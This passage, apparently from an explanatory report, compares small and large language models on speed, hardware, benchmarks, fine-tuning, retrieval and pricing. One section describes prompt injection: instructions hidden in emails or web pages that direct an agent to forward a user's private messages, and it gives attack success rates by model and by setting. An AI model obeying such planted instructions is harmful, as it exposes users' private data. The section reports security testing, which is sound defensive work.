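Real gains are usually smaller, since acceptance varies with the text and the checking pass takes a little extra time. In the four-token example, the large model does the arithmetic for five positions to gain 3.36 tokens, or about 1.5 times the usual arithmetic per token. This extra work costs the provider almost nothing when the chip would otherwise sit idle, but not in a full batch. Speculative decoding therefore suits customers who pay for speed better than those who pay for volume.

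Manohararajah and Thangarasa matched a small draft model to five open models with between 80 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. In simulation, it sped up writing for a single user by up to 6.6 times. Drafting is a real use for small models, even as large models improve, because better large models need drafting too. But it isn't a reason to sell a small model on its own. Some large models don't even need a separate drafter, because they have a small add-on that guesses the next few tokens from their internal state.

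### Chips built for speed

Some specialized chips avoid the slow reads from separate memory that limit decoding speed. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the computing units, so the parameters never have to leave the chip. If a model is too big for one wafer, Cerebras spreads its layers in order across several wafers.

Large models can also run fast. Willison showed a Cerebras system running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 2,000 tokens per second in October 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reports about 3,000 for gpt-oss-120B, which has 120 billion parameters.

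OpenAI first used this hardware for a smaller model. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second, but OpenAI placed its ability between that of the full GPT-5.3-Codex and an older mini model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*. In August, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, with no reduction in ability. OpenAI acknowledged in that announcement that real-time speed had usually meant choosing a smaller or more specialized model.

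Memory is the main constraint. At 4 bits per parameter, a wafer could hold eleven copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. gpt-oss-120B would need two wafers and Kimi K2.6 twelve, not counting users' caches. Groq, another chip company, takes the same approach with much smaller chips. Its first-generation chips had 230 megabytes of memory each, so even an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter needs at least 35 of them. Large models can run fast on such hardware, but they need a lot of it, which helps explain why OpenAI made wider access to Sol's Ultrafast mode depend on growth in capacity. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode later ran on Nvidia's general-purpose chips, so large models can also run fast without specialized hardware.

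A small model runs more slowly on an ordinary chip than its size suggests. Qwen3-1.7B reached only 445 tokens per second running alone on a B300, well below Sol's 750 on Cerebras. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute more than a millisecond of the time per token to software and the chip's programmable machinery, however small the model. That alone would keep any model on the chip below 1,000 tokens per second. Their test used standard serving software, and they estimate that careful tuning would roughly halve their chip's advantage over the B300.

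Their solution is to build the structure of one small model into the chip. The parameters can still be replaced, so the same chip can be switched from drafter to safety filter. Both the parameters and the users' caches stay on the chip. The design for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would serve twelve users at 19,921 tokens per second each, compared with about 190 each on a B300. A larger design, for 4 billion parameters, would serve four users at 13,998 tokens per second each. Exstill has not yet manufactured either chip, so these figures come from detailed simulations of the circuits.

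Speeds like these require a small model. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B would leave room on the smaller chip for just one conversation of 16,000 tokens, and Exstill had to redesign the model to fit twelve. Such models would likely be used for checks and decisions that are repeated many times alongside a larger model's work. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that a safety filter would return a result within a millisecond, 38 times faster than on a B300, and that an agent's average reasoning turn would drop from 2.46 seconds to 57 milliseconds. Over 200 consecutive turns, that would cut the wait from about eight minutes to 11 seconds.

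## Where do small models match large ones, and where do they fall short?

Speed and a low price help only if the answers are good enough for the job. Small models come close to large ones on short, repetitive or narrowly defined work, but fall behind on long tasks and on questions that depend on knowing many facts. The evidence for the lower tier comes mostly from the companies' own test results. Some of the best evidence for models that fit on a laptop comes from researchers who trained them for a single task.

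### Haiku beside its rivals

When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, it published the model's scores beside those of the older Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and its own mid-sized Sonnet 5.5, which costs twenty times as much per token. The table gives the scores as Rijo reproduced them. GDPval-AA scores are ratings, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | What it asks | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
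|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | Operate a real computer through long tasks | 72.4 | 15.7 | 48.9 | 83.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do professional tasks from a command line | 39.2 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 70.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Write code as an agent | 46.4 | not reported | 42.4 | 52.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer expert-level questions | 45.9 | 10.2 | not reported | 56.9 |
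| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | The same, with tools allowed | 57.4 | 18.7 | not reported | 64.5 |
| Chartography, no tools | Reason about images | 46.4 | 6.4 | 29.1 | 61.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Do office and professional work | 1620 | 735 | 1437 | 1840 |

Haiku beat Luna, which has the same list price, on every test where both have scores. Anthropic chose which tests to publish, so its comparison with a competitor deserves some caution. Anthropic has less reason to skew its comparison of Haiku with Sonnet, since it sells both.

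Haiku reached 89 percent of Sonnet's score on FrontierCode and 86 percent on OSWorld, but only 56 percent on Terminal-Bench. On GDPval-AA, Sonnet led by 220 points. If those ratings use the chess Elo scale, graders would prefer Sonnet's work about 78 percent of the time. A buyer would then get equal or better work from Haiku on roughly one job in five, at a twentieth of the token price.

Haiku 4.5 scored zero on a newer, much harder version of Terminal-Bench. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that the model scored 41.0 percent on the version used at the time. It also scored 50.7 percent on OSWorld, ahead of the larger Sonnet 4's 42.2 percent, though the newer version of that test is much harder too. Haiku 4.5 can still do what it could in 2025, so a company whose tasks haven't changed has no reason to care about the zero.

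Small models also trail larger ones by only a short time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5, the previous mid-sized model, scored 10.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Nine days after Sonnet 5.5 replaced it, the smaller Haiku 5.5 scored almost four times as high.

### Why long tasks are harder

The widest gap appeared in a test of hacking ability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that a pre-release Haiku 5.5, with its security safeguards switched off, completed 3.3 percent of a set of multi-stage challenges. Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1 percent and the larger Opus 5.5 completed 67.6 percent. Sonnet's success rate was about fourteen times Haiku's, even though Haiku nearly matches Sonnet on a FrontierCode task.

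Compounding errors explain part of the difference. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. If one model gets 99 percent of steps right and another gets 98 percent, they finish 90 and 82 percent of 10-step tasks, a difference a casual user might not notice. At 50 steps they finish 61 and 36 percent. At 200 steps they finish 13 and 2 percent, so the stronger model completes about seven times as many tasks. The formula exaggerates the decline because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but a weaker model is probably worse at noticing them too.

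Task length alone can't explain the gap, because OSWorld tasks are also long and Haiku does well on them. That is probably because many steps on a computer screen are easy, and a wrong click often shows up at once and can be undone. A wrong assumption early in a hacking attempt or a software repair may stay hidden until the end. Anthropic recommends Haiku for form filling, data entry, moving information between apps and small edits across many files, and Opus 5.5 for complex coding and knowledge work. Anthropic earns more when customers choose Opus, but its advice fits the scores.

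### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent may read, such as a hidden line telling it to forward the user's private messages. A cheap model that reads a lot of untrusted text is an obvious target, and older small models were easy to fool.

Anthropic (2026) tested its models on a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American governments' AI institutes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 83.2 percent of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1 percent against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0 percent against the larger Opus 5.5. Haiku has closed most of the gap with Opus 5.5 in a year, but attackers are still about seven times as likely to succeed against Haiku 5.5.

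Haiku 5.5 is most vulnerable to attack when it operates a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded in 24.4 percent of those cases, compared with 4.0 percent when it was using software tools and 0.2 percent when it was coding. Operating a computer includes the browser and desktop work for which Anthropic recommends Haiku. It seems reasonable to let it copy figures between a company's own apps, but not to let it browse the open web while logged in to someone's email, at least without extra protection. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it adds to its own products, and developers who build on the API can't assume they have the same ones.

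A second test was more reassuring. Anthropic ran 54 coding and computer scenarios 200 times each against an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier Claude models. Fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Haiku 5.5, about the same rate as against Anthropic's most advanced models. The same attacker had succeeded in 58 percent of coding attempts against Haiku 4.5. An attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 might succeed more often.

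When the harmful request comes from the user, size seems to matter much less. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3 percent of harmful coding requests, compared with 81.0 percent for Opus 5.5 and 85.2 percent for Sonnet 5.5. In the same test, Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9 percent of the permitted security work.

### A half-billion-parameter model on a narrow task

Haiku's size is undisclosed, so to see what a really small model can do, it helps to look at one of known size that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned such a model for relation extraction. The model gets a sentence with two marked names and labels the relation between them, such as "founded", "born in" or "no relation".

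The experiments used nine collections of labelled sentences, seven drawn from general text such as news, Wikipedia and other web pages, and two from biographies and fiction. Each collection has between 4 and 268 possible labels. Five open models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters were each trained in six ways: on general text, literary text or an even mixture of the two, with or without two worked examples in every prompt. Each run used at most 200,000 sentences.

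Christou and Tsoumakas used only one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers, for the training. They stored each model at 4 bits per parameter, froze it and trained only a small set of added parameters, between 8.7 and 121 million. Training took about 16 hours for each of the smallest models and up to 22 for the others.

For comparison, Christou and Tsoumakas gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same test sentences and the list of allowed labels, with no training on the task, no examples and no instruction to reason at length. They also trained RoBERTa, an older kind of model that picks a label from a fixed list instead of writing text.

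The scores in the table are F1, which combines precision (the share of reported relations that are right) and recall (the share of real relations that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. For each small model, the table shows the best of its trained versions for each kind of text, which slightly favors the small models.

| Model | Parameters | General text | Literary text |
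|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.844 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.826 | 0.796 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained for the task | undisclosed | 0.693 | 0.578 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained for the task | undisclosed | 0.662 | 0.530 |

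The best small model beat both large ones on all seven general collections. A 15-point lead over GPT-5.4 is too large to be luck, but differences of a point or two between the small models could be, because Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once.

The study also estimated speed for a prompt of about 150 tokens and a 5-token answer. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 should take about 22 milliseconds on the graphics card and 180 on an ordinary desktop processor. The 3-billion-parameter models should take about 45 milliseconds on the card and 850 to 900 on the processor. These are rough estimates, and the study has no matching times for the large models.

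### Why this comparison favours the small models

The small models had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of examples of how each collection uses its labels, while the large ones were given none. In the CoNLL04 collection, for example, the types of the two named things completely determine which of the five relations applies, so a lookup table with no language model scores a perfect 1. The tuned models learned this pattern and scored about 0.99, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.926.

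The scoring was also strict, giving no credit for "inception" where the collection used "org:founded", even though the two mean nearly the same thing. On literary text, about 13 percent of GPT-5.4's answers weren't on the list of allowed labels. Software that forces a model to choose from the list would have prevented that.

Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge this and don't argue that small models are inherently better. The fairest test would tune both the small and large models, or at least use carefully written prompts for the large ones. They cite a 2023 study that hints at the likely result. Li and colleagues rephrased relation extraction as a series of questions, and ChatGPT, with no training on the task, came close to purpose-trained systems on TACRED, one of the same seven general collections.

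Christou and Tsoumakas also compared two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The larger version was no better on general text but scored 3.7 points higher overall. RoBERTa, with a quarter of the smaller Qwen's parameters, did about as well on general text. Once a model has enough examples of this task, extra size adds little, so a fine-tuned flagship might not beat a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model by much. But they did not fine-tune a flagship, and both of the large models they used have since had successors.

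A model with half a billion parameters is enough for this job if someone has the labelled sentences. Without them, a large model's 0.69 may be the best score available.

The tuned models were also brittle. Those under a billion parameters that had trained with two worked examples in each prompt averaged 0.78 when the test prompts also had examples and 0.37 when they didn't. One version of SmolLM3 scored zero because it wrote out its reasoning where the label should have been. The smallest models tended to answer "no relation" when a sentence only implied one, such as when it said that someone had graduated from a school but not that they were educated there. Someone has to maintain the exact prompt format for as long as such a model is in use, work that a more flexible model largely avoids.

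### Facts take up parameters

Small models do relation extraction well because most of the information they need is in the sentence, and training only has to teach them a rule for turning sentences into labels.

Factual recall, by contrast, depends on what a model has stored. A model can't work out the date of a minor battle from the question or by reasoning about other battles. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, whose facts they could count exactly, and estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up 8 bits. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on random data, which a model can only memorize, and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

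At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model can hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, could hold about 700 gigabytes. Better engineering can help a small model use its capacity well, but can't increase that capacity much. Small models fail first on uncommon facts, which appear too rarely in the training text for them to retain.

Google tested different sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from March 2025. The Natural Questions and TriviaQA benchmarks test knowledge of facts. In PIQA, a model picks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task makes sense, so guessing scores 50 percent.

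| Gemma 3 parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.5% | 39.8% | 73.8% |
| 4 billion | 20.0% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| 12 billion | 31.4% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 27 billion | 36.1% | 85.5% | 83.3% |

The score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, almost quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, while the score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, rises by less than 10 points. Someone who chats with a 1-billion-parameter model about everyday matters could therefore easily overestimate how much it knows.

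### How far looking things up helps

A model that can search doesn't have to remember everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools raised Haiku 5.5's score by 11.5 points and Sonnet 5.5's by 7.6. Haiku with tools scored 57.4 percent, slightly higher than Sonnet's 56.9 percent without them. When both had tools, Sonnet led by 7 points, down from 11 without them. The exam tests reasoning as well as recall, so search can't be expected to close the whole gap.

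Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent*, tested a 7-billion-parameter medical model from their company, John Snow Labs. It scored 89.4 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but only 24.0 percent when diagnosing patients from 915 long and difficult case histories. A 32-billion-parameter version did no better on the case histories, at 22.2 percent.

Bayeshi and colleagues then put the smaller model through a fixed procedure:

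1. The model rewrites the case as a list of facts, including symptoms the patient doesn't have. Later steps may use no other facts about the patient.
2. It writes a short search query, and a search system returns abstracts from more than 200 million scholarly records.
3. It proposes about four possible diagnoses.
4. It searches again for findings that would tell the candidates apart, then lists the evidence for and against each, quoting the patient's facts word for word. Software deletes any line whose quotation doesn't match the list from step 1.
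5. It chooses one of the candidates and may not add new facts.

Accuracy rose to 60.1 percent, about 10 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each case took 24 seconds, used about 24,000 tokens and cost 0.72 cents, against 1.1 cents for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.28 for Gemini.

The 36-point gain comes from the searches and all the other steps together, so it doesn't measure what the searches contribute alone. The second search and the matching of quotations against facts address reasoning errors at least as much as gaps in knowledge. Bayeshi and colleagues also found that the procedure can correct cases that large models get wrong. A large model given the same help would presumably improve too. Both comparison models were also old by late 2026. The result shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can do useful work on hard cases when a lot of software guides it, but four in ten diagnoses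 were still wrong, so a doctor would have to check every answer.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation gives a small model (the student) better training data than ordinary text, because the larger model (the teacher) often writes out its reasoning. Web pages seldom show every step of a solution, and they rarely cover exactly the tasks a developer cares about. A teacher can generate clean examples of those tasks in any quantity. The developer pays to generate the reasoning once, and the student can then imitate it at low cost.

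Distillation teaches a small model skills more readily than facts, because the model's storage capacity stays the same. The small model can also pick up errors from the larger model it learns from.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled the passages of fiction in one of the relation-extraction study's two literary collections, and the small models trained on those labels. On passages it hadn't seen, SmolLM3 scored 0.749, compared with 0.324 for GPT-5.4 and 0.334 for Sonnet 4.6.

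The test measures agreement with GPT-4o, and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on GPT-4o's labels. Its lead over GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't mean that it understands novels twice as well. GPT-4o was given a list of 48 relations but also used 90 that weren't on it, though these made up only 2.3 percent of the labelled relations. With those 90 removed, SmolLM3 still led GPT-5.4 by 0.757 to 0.440. On the other literary collection, which people had annotated, its lead was much smaller, 0.917 to 0.832. That is probably closer to the real benefit of training for the task.

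Better training data can also mean more carefully chosen text. Microsoft's Phi models, which trained partly on synthetic text written in the style of textbooks, approached or passed much larger models on some mathematics and coding tests. But more text of the right kind doesn't always help. Christou and Tsoumakas trained Llama 3.2 on about 80 million tokens of literature before training it on labelled sentences, and its score on the literary task rose by 0.001. The labelled examples were enough to teach it the task.

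It is much harder to say what caused the improvement in the lower tier. Haiku's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 10.2 to 45.9 percent in a year. Distillation, better data, a larger model and more reasoning tokens could all have contributed, and Anthropic hasn't published enough to separate their effects. Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with an effort setting, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

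### OpenAI stops offering fine-tuning

A company that wants a specialised small model needs either the model's parameters or a provider that will train it. OpenAI used to offer this training, but by November 2026 it had closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users could continue only for the coming months. It still listed training prices for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both marked for retirement. When OpenAI retires them, customers will lose the versions they tuned.

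The tuning service had already become poor value for simple work. Running a tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, more than six times the price of the much newer GPT-6 Luna without tuning. A customer who once tuned a model to sort support messages may find that Luna sorts them well enough with a good prompt.

Customers who still need tuning have to find another provider that offers it or turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All five small models in the relation-extraction study are open-weight. The owner of a tuned open-weight model can keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts, because no provider can retire it. A half-billion-parameter model is small enough to tune overnight on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K3's files alone would fill that memory 65 times over.

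## How do providers price their cheaper models?

A company that pays to use a provider's cheap model depends on the prices the provider sets. Since 2024, Anthropic has quadrupled the price of its cheapest current model and later cut it by 90%, OpenAI has cut a price by about as much, and Google's cheapest line has become more expensive with each generation. Running costs explain only part of these changes. Providers also consider what rivals charge, what customers will pay, and how a cheap model affects sales of an expensive one.

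### Haiku's price went up before it came down

Anthropic launched Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. In October 2024 it announced a successor, Claude 3.5 Haiku, apparently at the same price, but on November 4 it quadrupled that price to $1 and $5. According to Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already* (2024), Anthropic said the new Haiku had beaten Claude 3 Opus, its previous flagship, on many benchmarks, so it had raised the model's price "to reflect its increase in intelligence". Anthropic didn't mention running costs, which suggests it charged more because the model was worth more to customers.

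Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. A year later it released Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of those prices. The most expensive Claude model also changed in that time, so the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive models has changed a great deal.

| Date | Newest Haiku (input / output) | Most expensive current Claude (input / output) | Gap |
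|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku, $0.25 / $1.25 | Claude 3 Opus, $15 / $75 | 60 times |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1 / $5 | Claude 3 Opus, $15 / $75 | 15 times |
| November 2025 | Haiku 4.5, $1 / $5 | Opus 4.5, $5 / $25 | 5 times |
| July 2026 | Haiku 4.5, $1 / $5 | Fable 5, $10 / $50 | 10 times |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5, $0.10 / $0.50 | Fable 5.1, $10 / $50 | 100 times |
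| November 2026 | Haiku 5.5, $0.10 / $0.50 | Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 | 80 times |

In less than a year, Anthropic's most expensive model went from costing 5 times as much as its cheapest to 100 times as much. Anthropic doubled the top price by placing Fable above Opus, and it cut Haiku's price by a factor of ten. The drop since 2024 is smaller, as Haiku 5.5 costs only 60 percent less than Claude 3 Haiku did then.

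The 90 percent cut applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which made up about 90 percent of earlier requests, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. Longer prompts cost $0.50 and $2.50, half the old price. Kanchwala's headline gives an overall saving of around 75 percent, which would fit if the long prompts, a tenth of requests, had accounted for about three-eighths of customers' spending. Haiku 5.5 also uses about a quarter more tokens for the same text, so the real saving is nearer 87 percent on short prompts and 37 percent on long ones.

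### OpenAI's 80 percent cut

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Luna, Terra and Sol, which Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* compared to "good," "better," and "best". In the preview announcement, which Willison (2026) quoted on June 26, Luna's price was a fifth of Sol's. On July 30, three weeks after the general release, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, and left Sol's unchanged. By November it had replaced all three with newer versions.

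| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2026 (GPT-5.6) | $1 / $6 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| July 30, 2026 (GPT-5.6) | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2 / $12 | $5 / $30 |
| November 2026 (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol) | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1 / $5 | $2 / $10 |

OpenAI presented the July price cuts as savings passed on to customers. It said that using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the code that runs on its chips had lowered the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and that Sol's experiments had also made generating tokens more than 15 percent more efficient. It described the rewriting as mostly finding work the chips could do in advance, skip or do in parallel.

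If both gains applied fully to Luna and didn't overlap, its serving cost would fall to 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70 percent of its earlier level. OpenAI could then have cut the $1 launch price to about 70 cents and kept the same percentage margin, but it cut the price to 20 cents. The published gains therefore explain about 30 cents of the 80-cent cut, leaving about 50 cents unexplained.

Some of the remainder could be a cost saving that OpenAI didn't publish. A newly launched model, for example, may not yet have enough users to fill its batches, so its costs could fall as usage grows. But a general cost saving would not explain why OpenAI treated the three models so differently. Terra's price cut happened to equal the 20 percent saving, while Sol's customers got no price cut, only the option of a faster mode at double the price. OpenAI seems to have chosen which prices to cut, and to have cut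 Luna's by far more than it saved.

### The price lists in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta now charge the same price for short prompts in the lower tier, but other details of their pricing differ. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is text the customer has sent before and the provider has kept in processed form. The last column compares each model with the same company's flagship.

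| Model | Input / output | Cached input | Discount for slower processing | Price for long prompts | Flagship costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 | 50% | $0.50 / $2.50 above 100,000 tokens | 80 times as much |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 | 30% to 50% | $0.20 / $0.75 above 272,000 tokens | 80 times as much |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.004 | not known | $0.30 / $1.50 above 200,000 tokens | 40 times as much |
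| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.075 | 50% | no increase | 2.7 times as much |

OpenAI is changing its discounts for slower processing. In September, it listed a 50 percent discount on Luna. By November, it was winding down Flex, one of its half-price services, and offering 30 percent off background requests that finish within two hours and 40 percent off those that finish within eight.

The thresholds for long prompts can matter more than any discount, because the higher rate applies to the whole request. Sending a 150,000-token document to Haiku in one piece costs 7.5 cents, but sending it in two halves costs 1.5 cents. The whole document would cost 1.5 cents with Luna or Ember. Longer caches make long prompts more expensive to serve, but that cost rises smoothly, while Haiku's price jumps fivefold above 100,000 tokens. The price steps are a commercial choice, and they differ among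 the three companies.

Caching narrows the price gap between the cheapest models and the flagships. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna for new text but only 40 times as much for cached text, because OpenAI cut Astra's cached rate from $1 to $0.40 when GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6 in November. Rijo reported that in October Anthropic halved the cached rate of Sonnet 5.5 to $0.10. Sonnet costs 20 times as much as Haiku for new text and 10 times as much for cached text. Customers whose agents reread a long conversation at every step pay mostly for cached text, so these cuts make larger models more competitive for the customers who use the most tokens.

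### Google went the other way

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is the cheapest model in the Gemini 4 family, but it costs 15 times as much as the other three models on short prompts. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a "daily driver for agentic workflows". At its launch on November 12, it cost only 25 percent less than Google's much larger Carbon and Argon, which were on an introductory offer of $2 and $10. Their prices doubled to $4 and $20 on December 1. *llm-gemini 0.37* (Willison, 2026) gave Hydrogen's discount from that date as 75 percent, but its $1.50 price is 62.5 percent less than $4.

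Hydrogen compares better on long prompts because its price is flat, as Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster, lower-cost model* (2026) pointed out. Reading a 300,000-token prompt costs 45 cents with Hydrogen, 15 with Haiku, 9 with Ember and 6 with Luna. Hydrogen still costs 3 to 7.5 times as much as the others, down from a gap of 15 times.

Google sells cheaper models, but they are older. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* still lists four generations of the Flash-Lite line, and each generation costs more than the one before.

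| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $0.075 | $0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 |

Output prices rose more than eightfold along this line, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower tiers became much cheaper. Hydrogen's price matches the standard rate of Google's mid-priced Flash models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which will cost $1.50 and $7.50 once its own introductory offer ends on December 31. Hydrogen is therefore closer in price to GPT-6.1 Terra or Sonnet 5.5 than to Haiku, whatever its place in Google's range, and Google sells no current model at Haiku's price.

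### Why sell a worse version?

Training a model is expensive, but answering one more request costs little. A provider with one model and one price must either charge a lot and lose customers who can't afford it, or charge little and earn less from customers who would have paid more. It can avoid this choice by also selling a weaker model at a lower price. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian called this practice versioning in a 1998 article in *Harvard Business Review*.

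A provider might have two customers that send the same number of requests a month: a law firm that needs careful work and an online shop that wants its messages sorted. Serving either one costs $50 a month with the strong model and $10 with the weak one. The most each would pay per month is as follows.

| | Law firm | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | $1,000 | $150 |
| Weak model | $140 | $100 |

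If the provider sells only the strong model, its most profitable price is $1,000. The firm buys, the shop doesn't, and the profit is $950. At $150 both would buy, but the profit would be only $200.

Now the provider adds the weak model at $100, and the shop buys it. The weak model is worth $140 to the firm, so the firm would gain $40 by buying it too. To keep the firm on the strong model, the provider has to offer it at least the same gain, so it lowers the strong model's price to $960. The provider makes a profit of $910 from the firm and $90 from the shop, or $1,000 in total. That is $50 more than before, while the firm saves $40 and the shop now has a model it can afford.

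The provider would gain even if the weak model saved nothing on running costs. If serving the shop cost $50 with either model, the profit would be $960, still above $950. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes manufacturers who deliberately made a finished product worse so that they could sell it for less. Intel sold a version of its 486 processor with the mathematics unit disabled, and IBM sold a laser printer that differed from its standard one mainly in printing at half the speed. The paper shows that such damage can leave every buyer at least as well off, as it does here.

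A small model uses fewer chips, so it is not quite a damaged good. Some other versions on the price lists come closer. A provider can sell the same model more cheaply to customers who accept a delay, and charge extra for faster output. Google also uses privacy to separate its customers. According to its *Gemini Developer API pricing*, Google can use content from developers on the free tier, but not from paying customers, to improve its products.

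### When the cheap version gets too good

Versioning stops being profitable if the weak model becomes good enough for the customer who was paying for the strong one. Suppose the weak model improves until the law firm would pay $300 for it, while the shop still values it at $100. The firm would gain $200 by buying the weak model at $100, so the provider has to lower the strong model's price to $800 to keep the firm from switching. The provider then makes $840, compared with $950 if it sold only the strong model. In general, adding a weak model raises profit only if the profit from new customers exceeds the discount needed to keep existing customers on the strong model.

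A provider whose small model rivals its larger one could withdraw the small model, raise its price, or improve the larger one. Anthropic raised Haiku's price in November 2024, when the new Haiku had overtaken Claude 3 Opus on many tests. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was protecting Opus, but it shows why a company might worry about a small model that is both cheap and good.

If a rival already sells an equally good weak model for $100, the law firm can get its $200 gain there, so the provider can't charge it more than $800 for the strong model. Refusing to sell a weak model no longer protects the strong model's price, and it loses the shop's business to the rival. If both providers sell a weak model, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price can fall towards the $10 it costs to serve. At $10, the law firm would gain $290 by switching, so the strong model could cost no more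 than $710.

A flagship's price depends on how much better it is than the provider's cheap model, so providers have a strong reason to keep that gap wide. This may also explain why a company would keep its cheap model at $1 and $5 for a year and then suddenly cut the price by 90 percent. Once a good rival model costs a tenth as much, the high price no longer protects the flagship.

### What sets the price of the lower tier?

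The $0.10 and $0.50 that three companies charge could reflect what a small model costs to serve, competition, price discrimination (charging customers according to what they will pay) or an attempt to sell more of the flagship. All four explanations can be true at once, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Serving cost sets a floor on price. The companies don't publish that cost, but prices for open-weight models help indicate it, because any company can host these models without earning back the cost of training, and competition between hosts should push prices towards the cost of running them. LMMarketCap's *google ai pricing*, a price-comparison page, lists Google's open Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, at $0.12 for input and $0.37 for output. A customer who sends about 6.5 input tokens for every output token would pay the same for it as for Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6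 Luna. The lower tier's price could therefore plausibly cover the cost of running a model of that size, though Haiku and Luna may be larger or smaller than Gemma.

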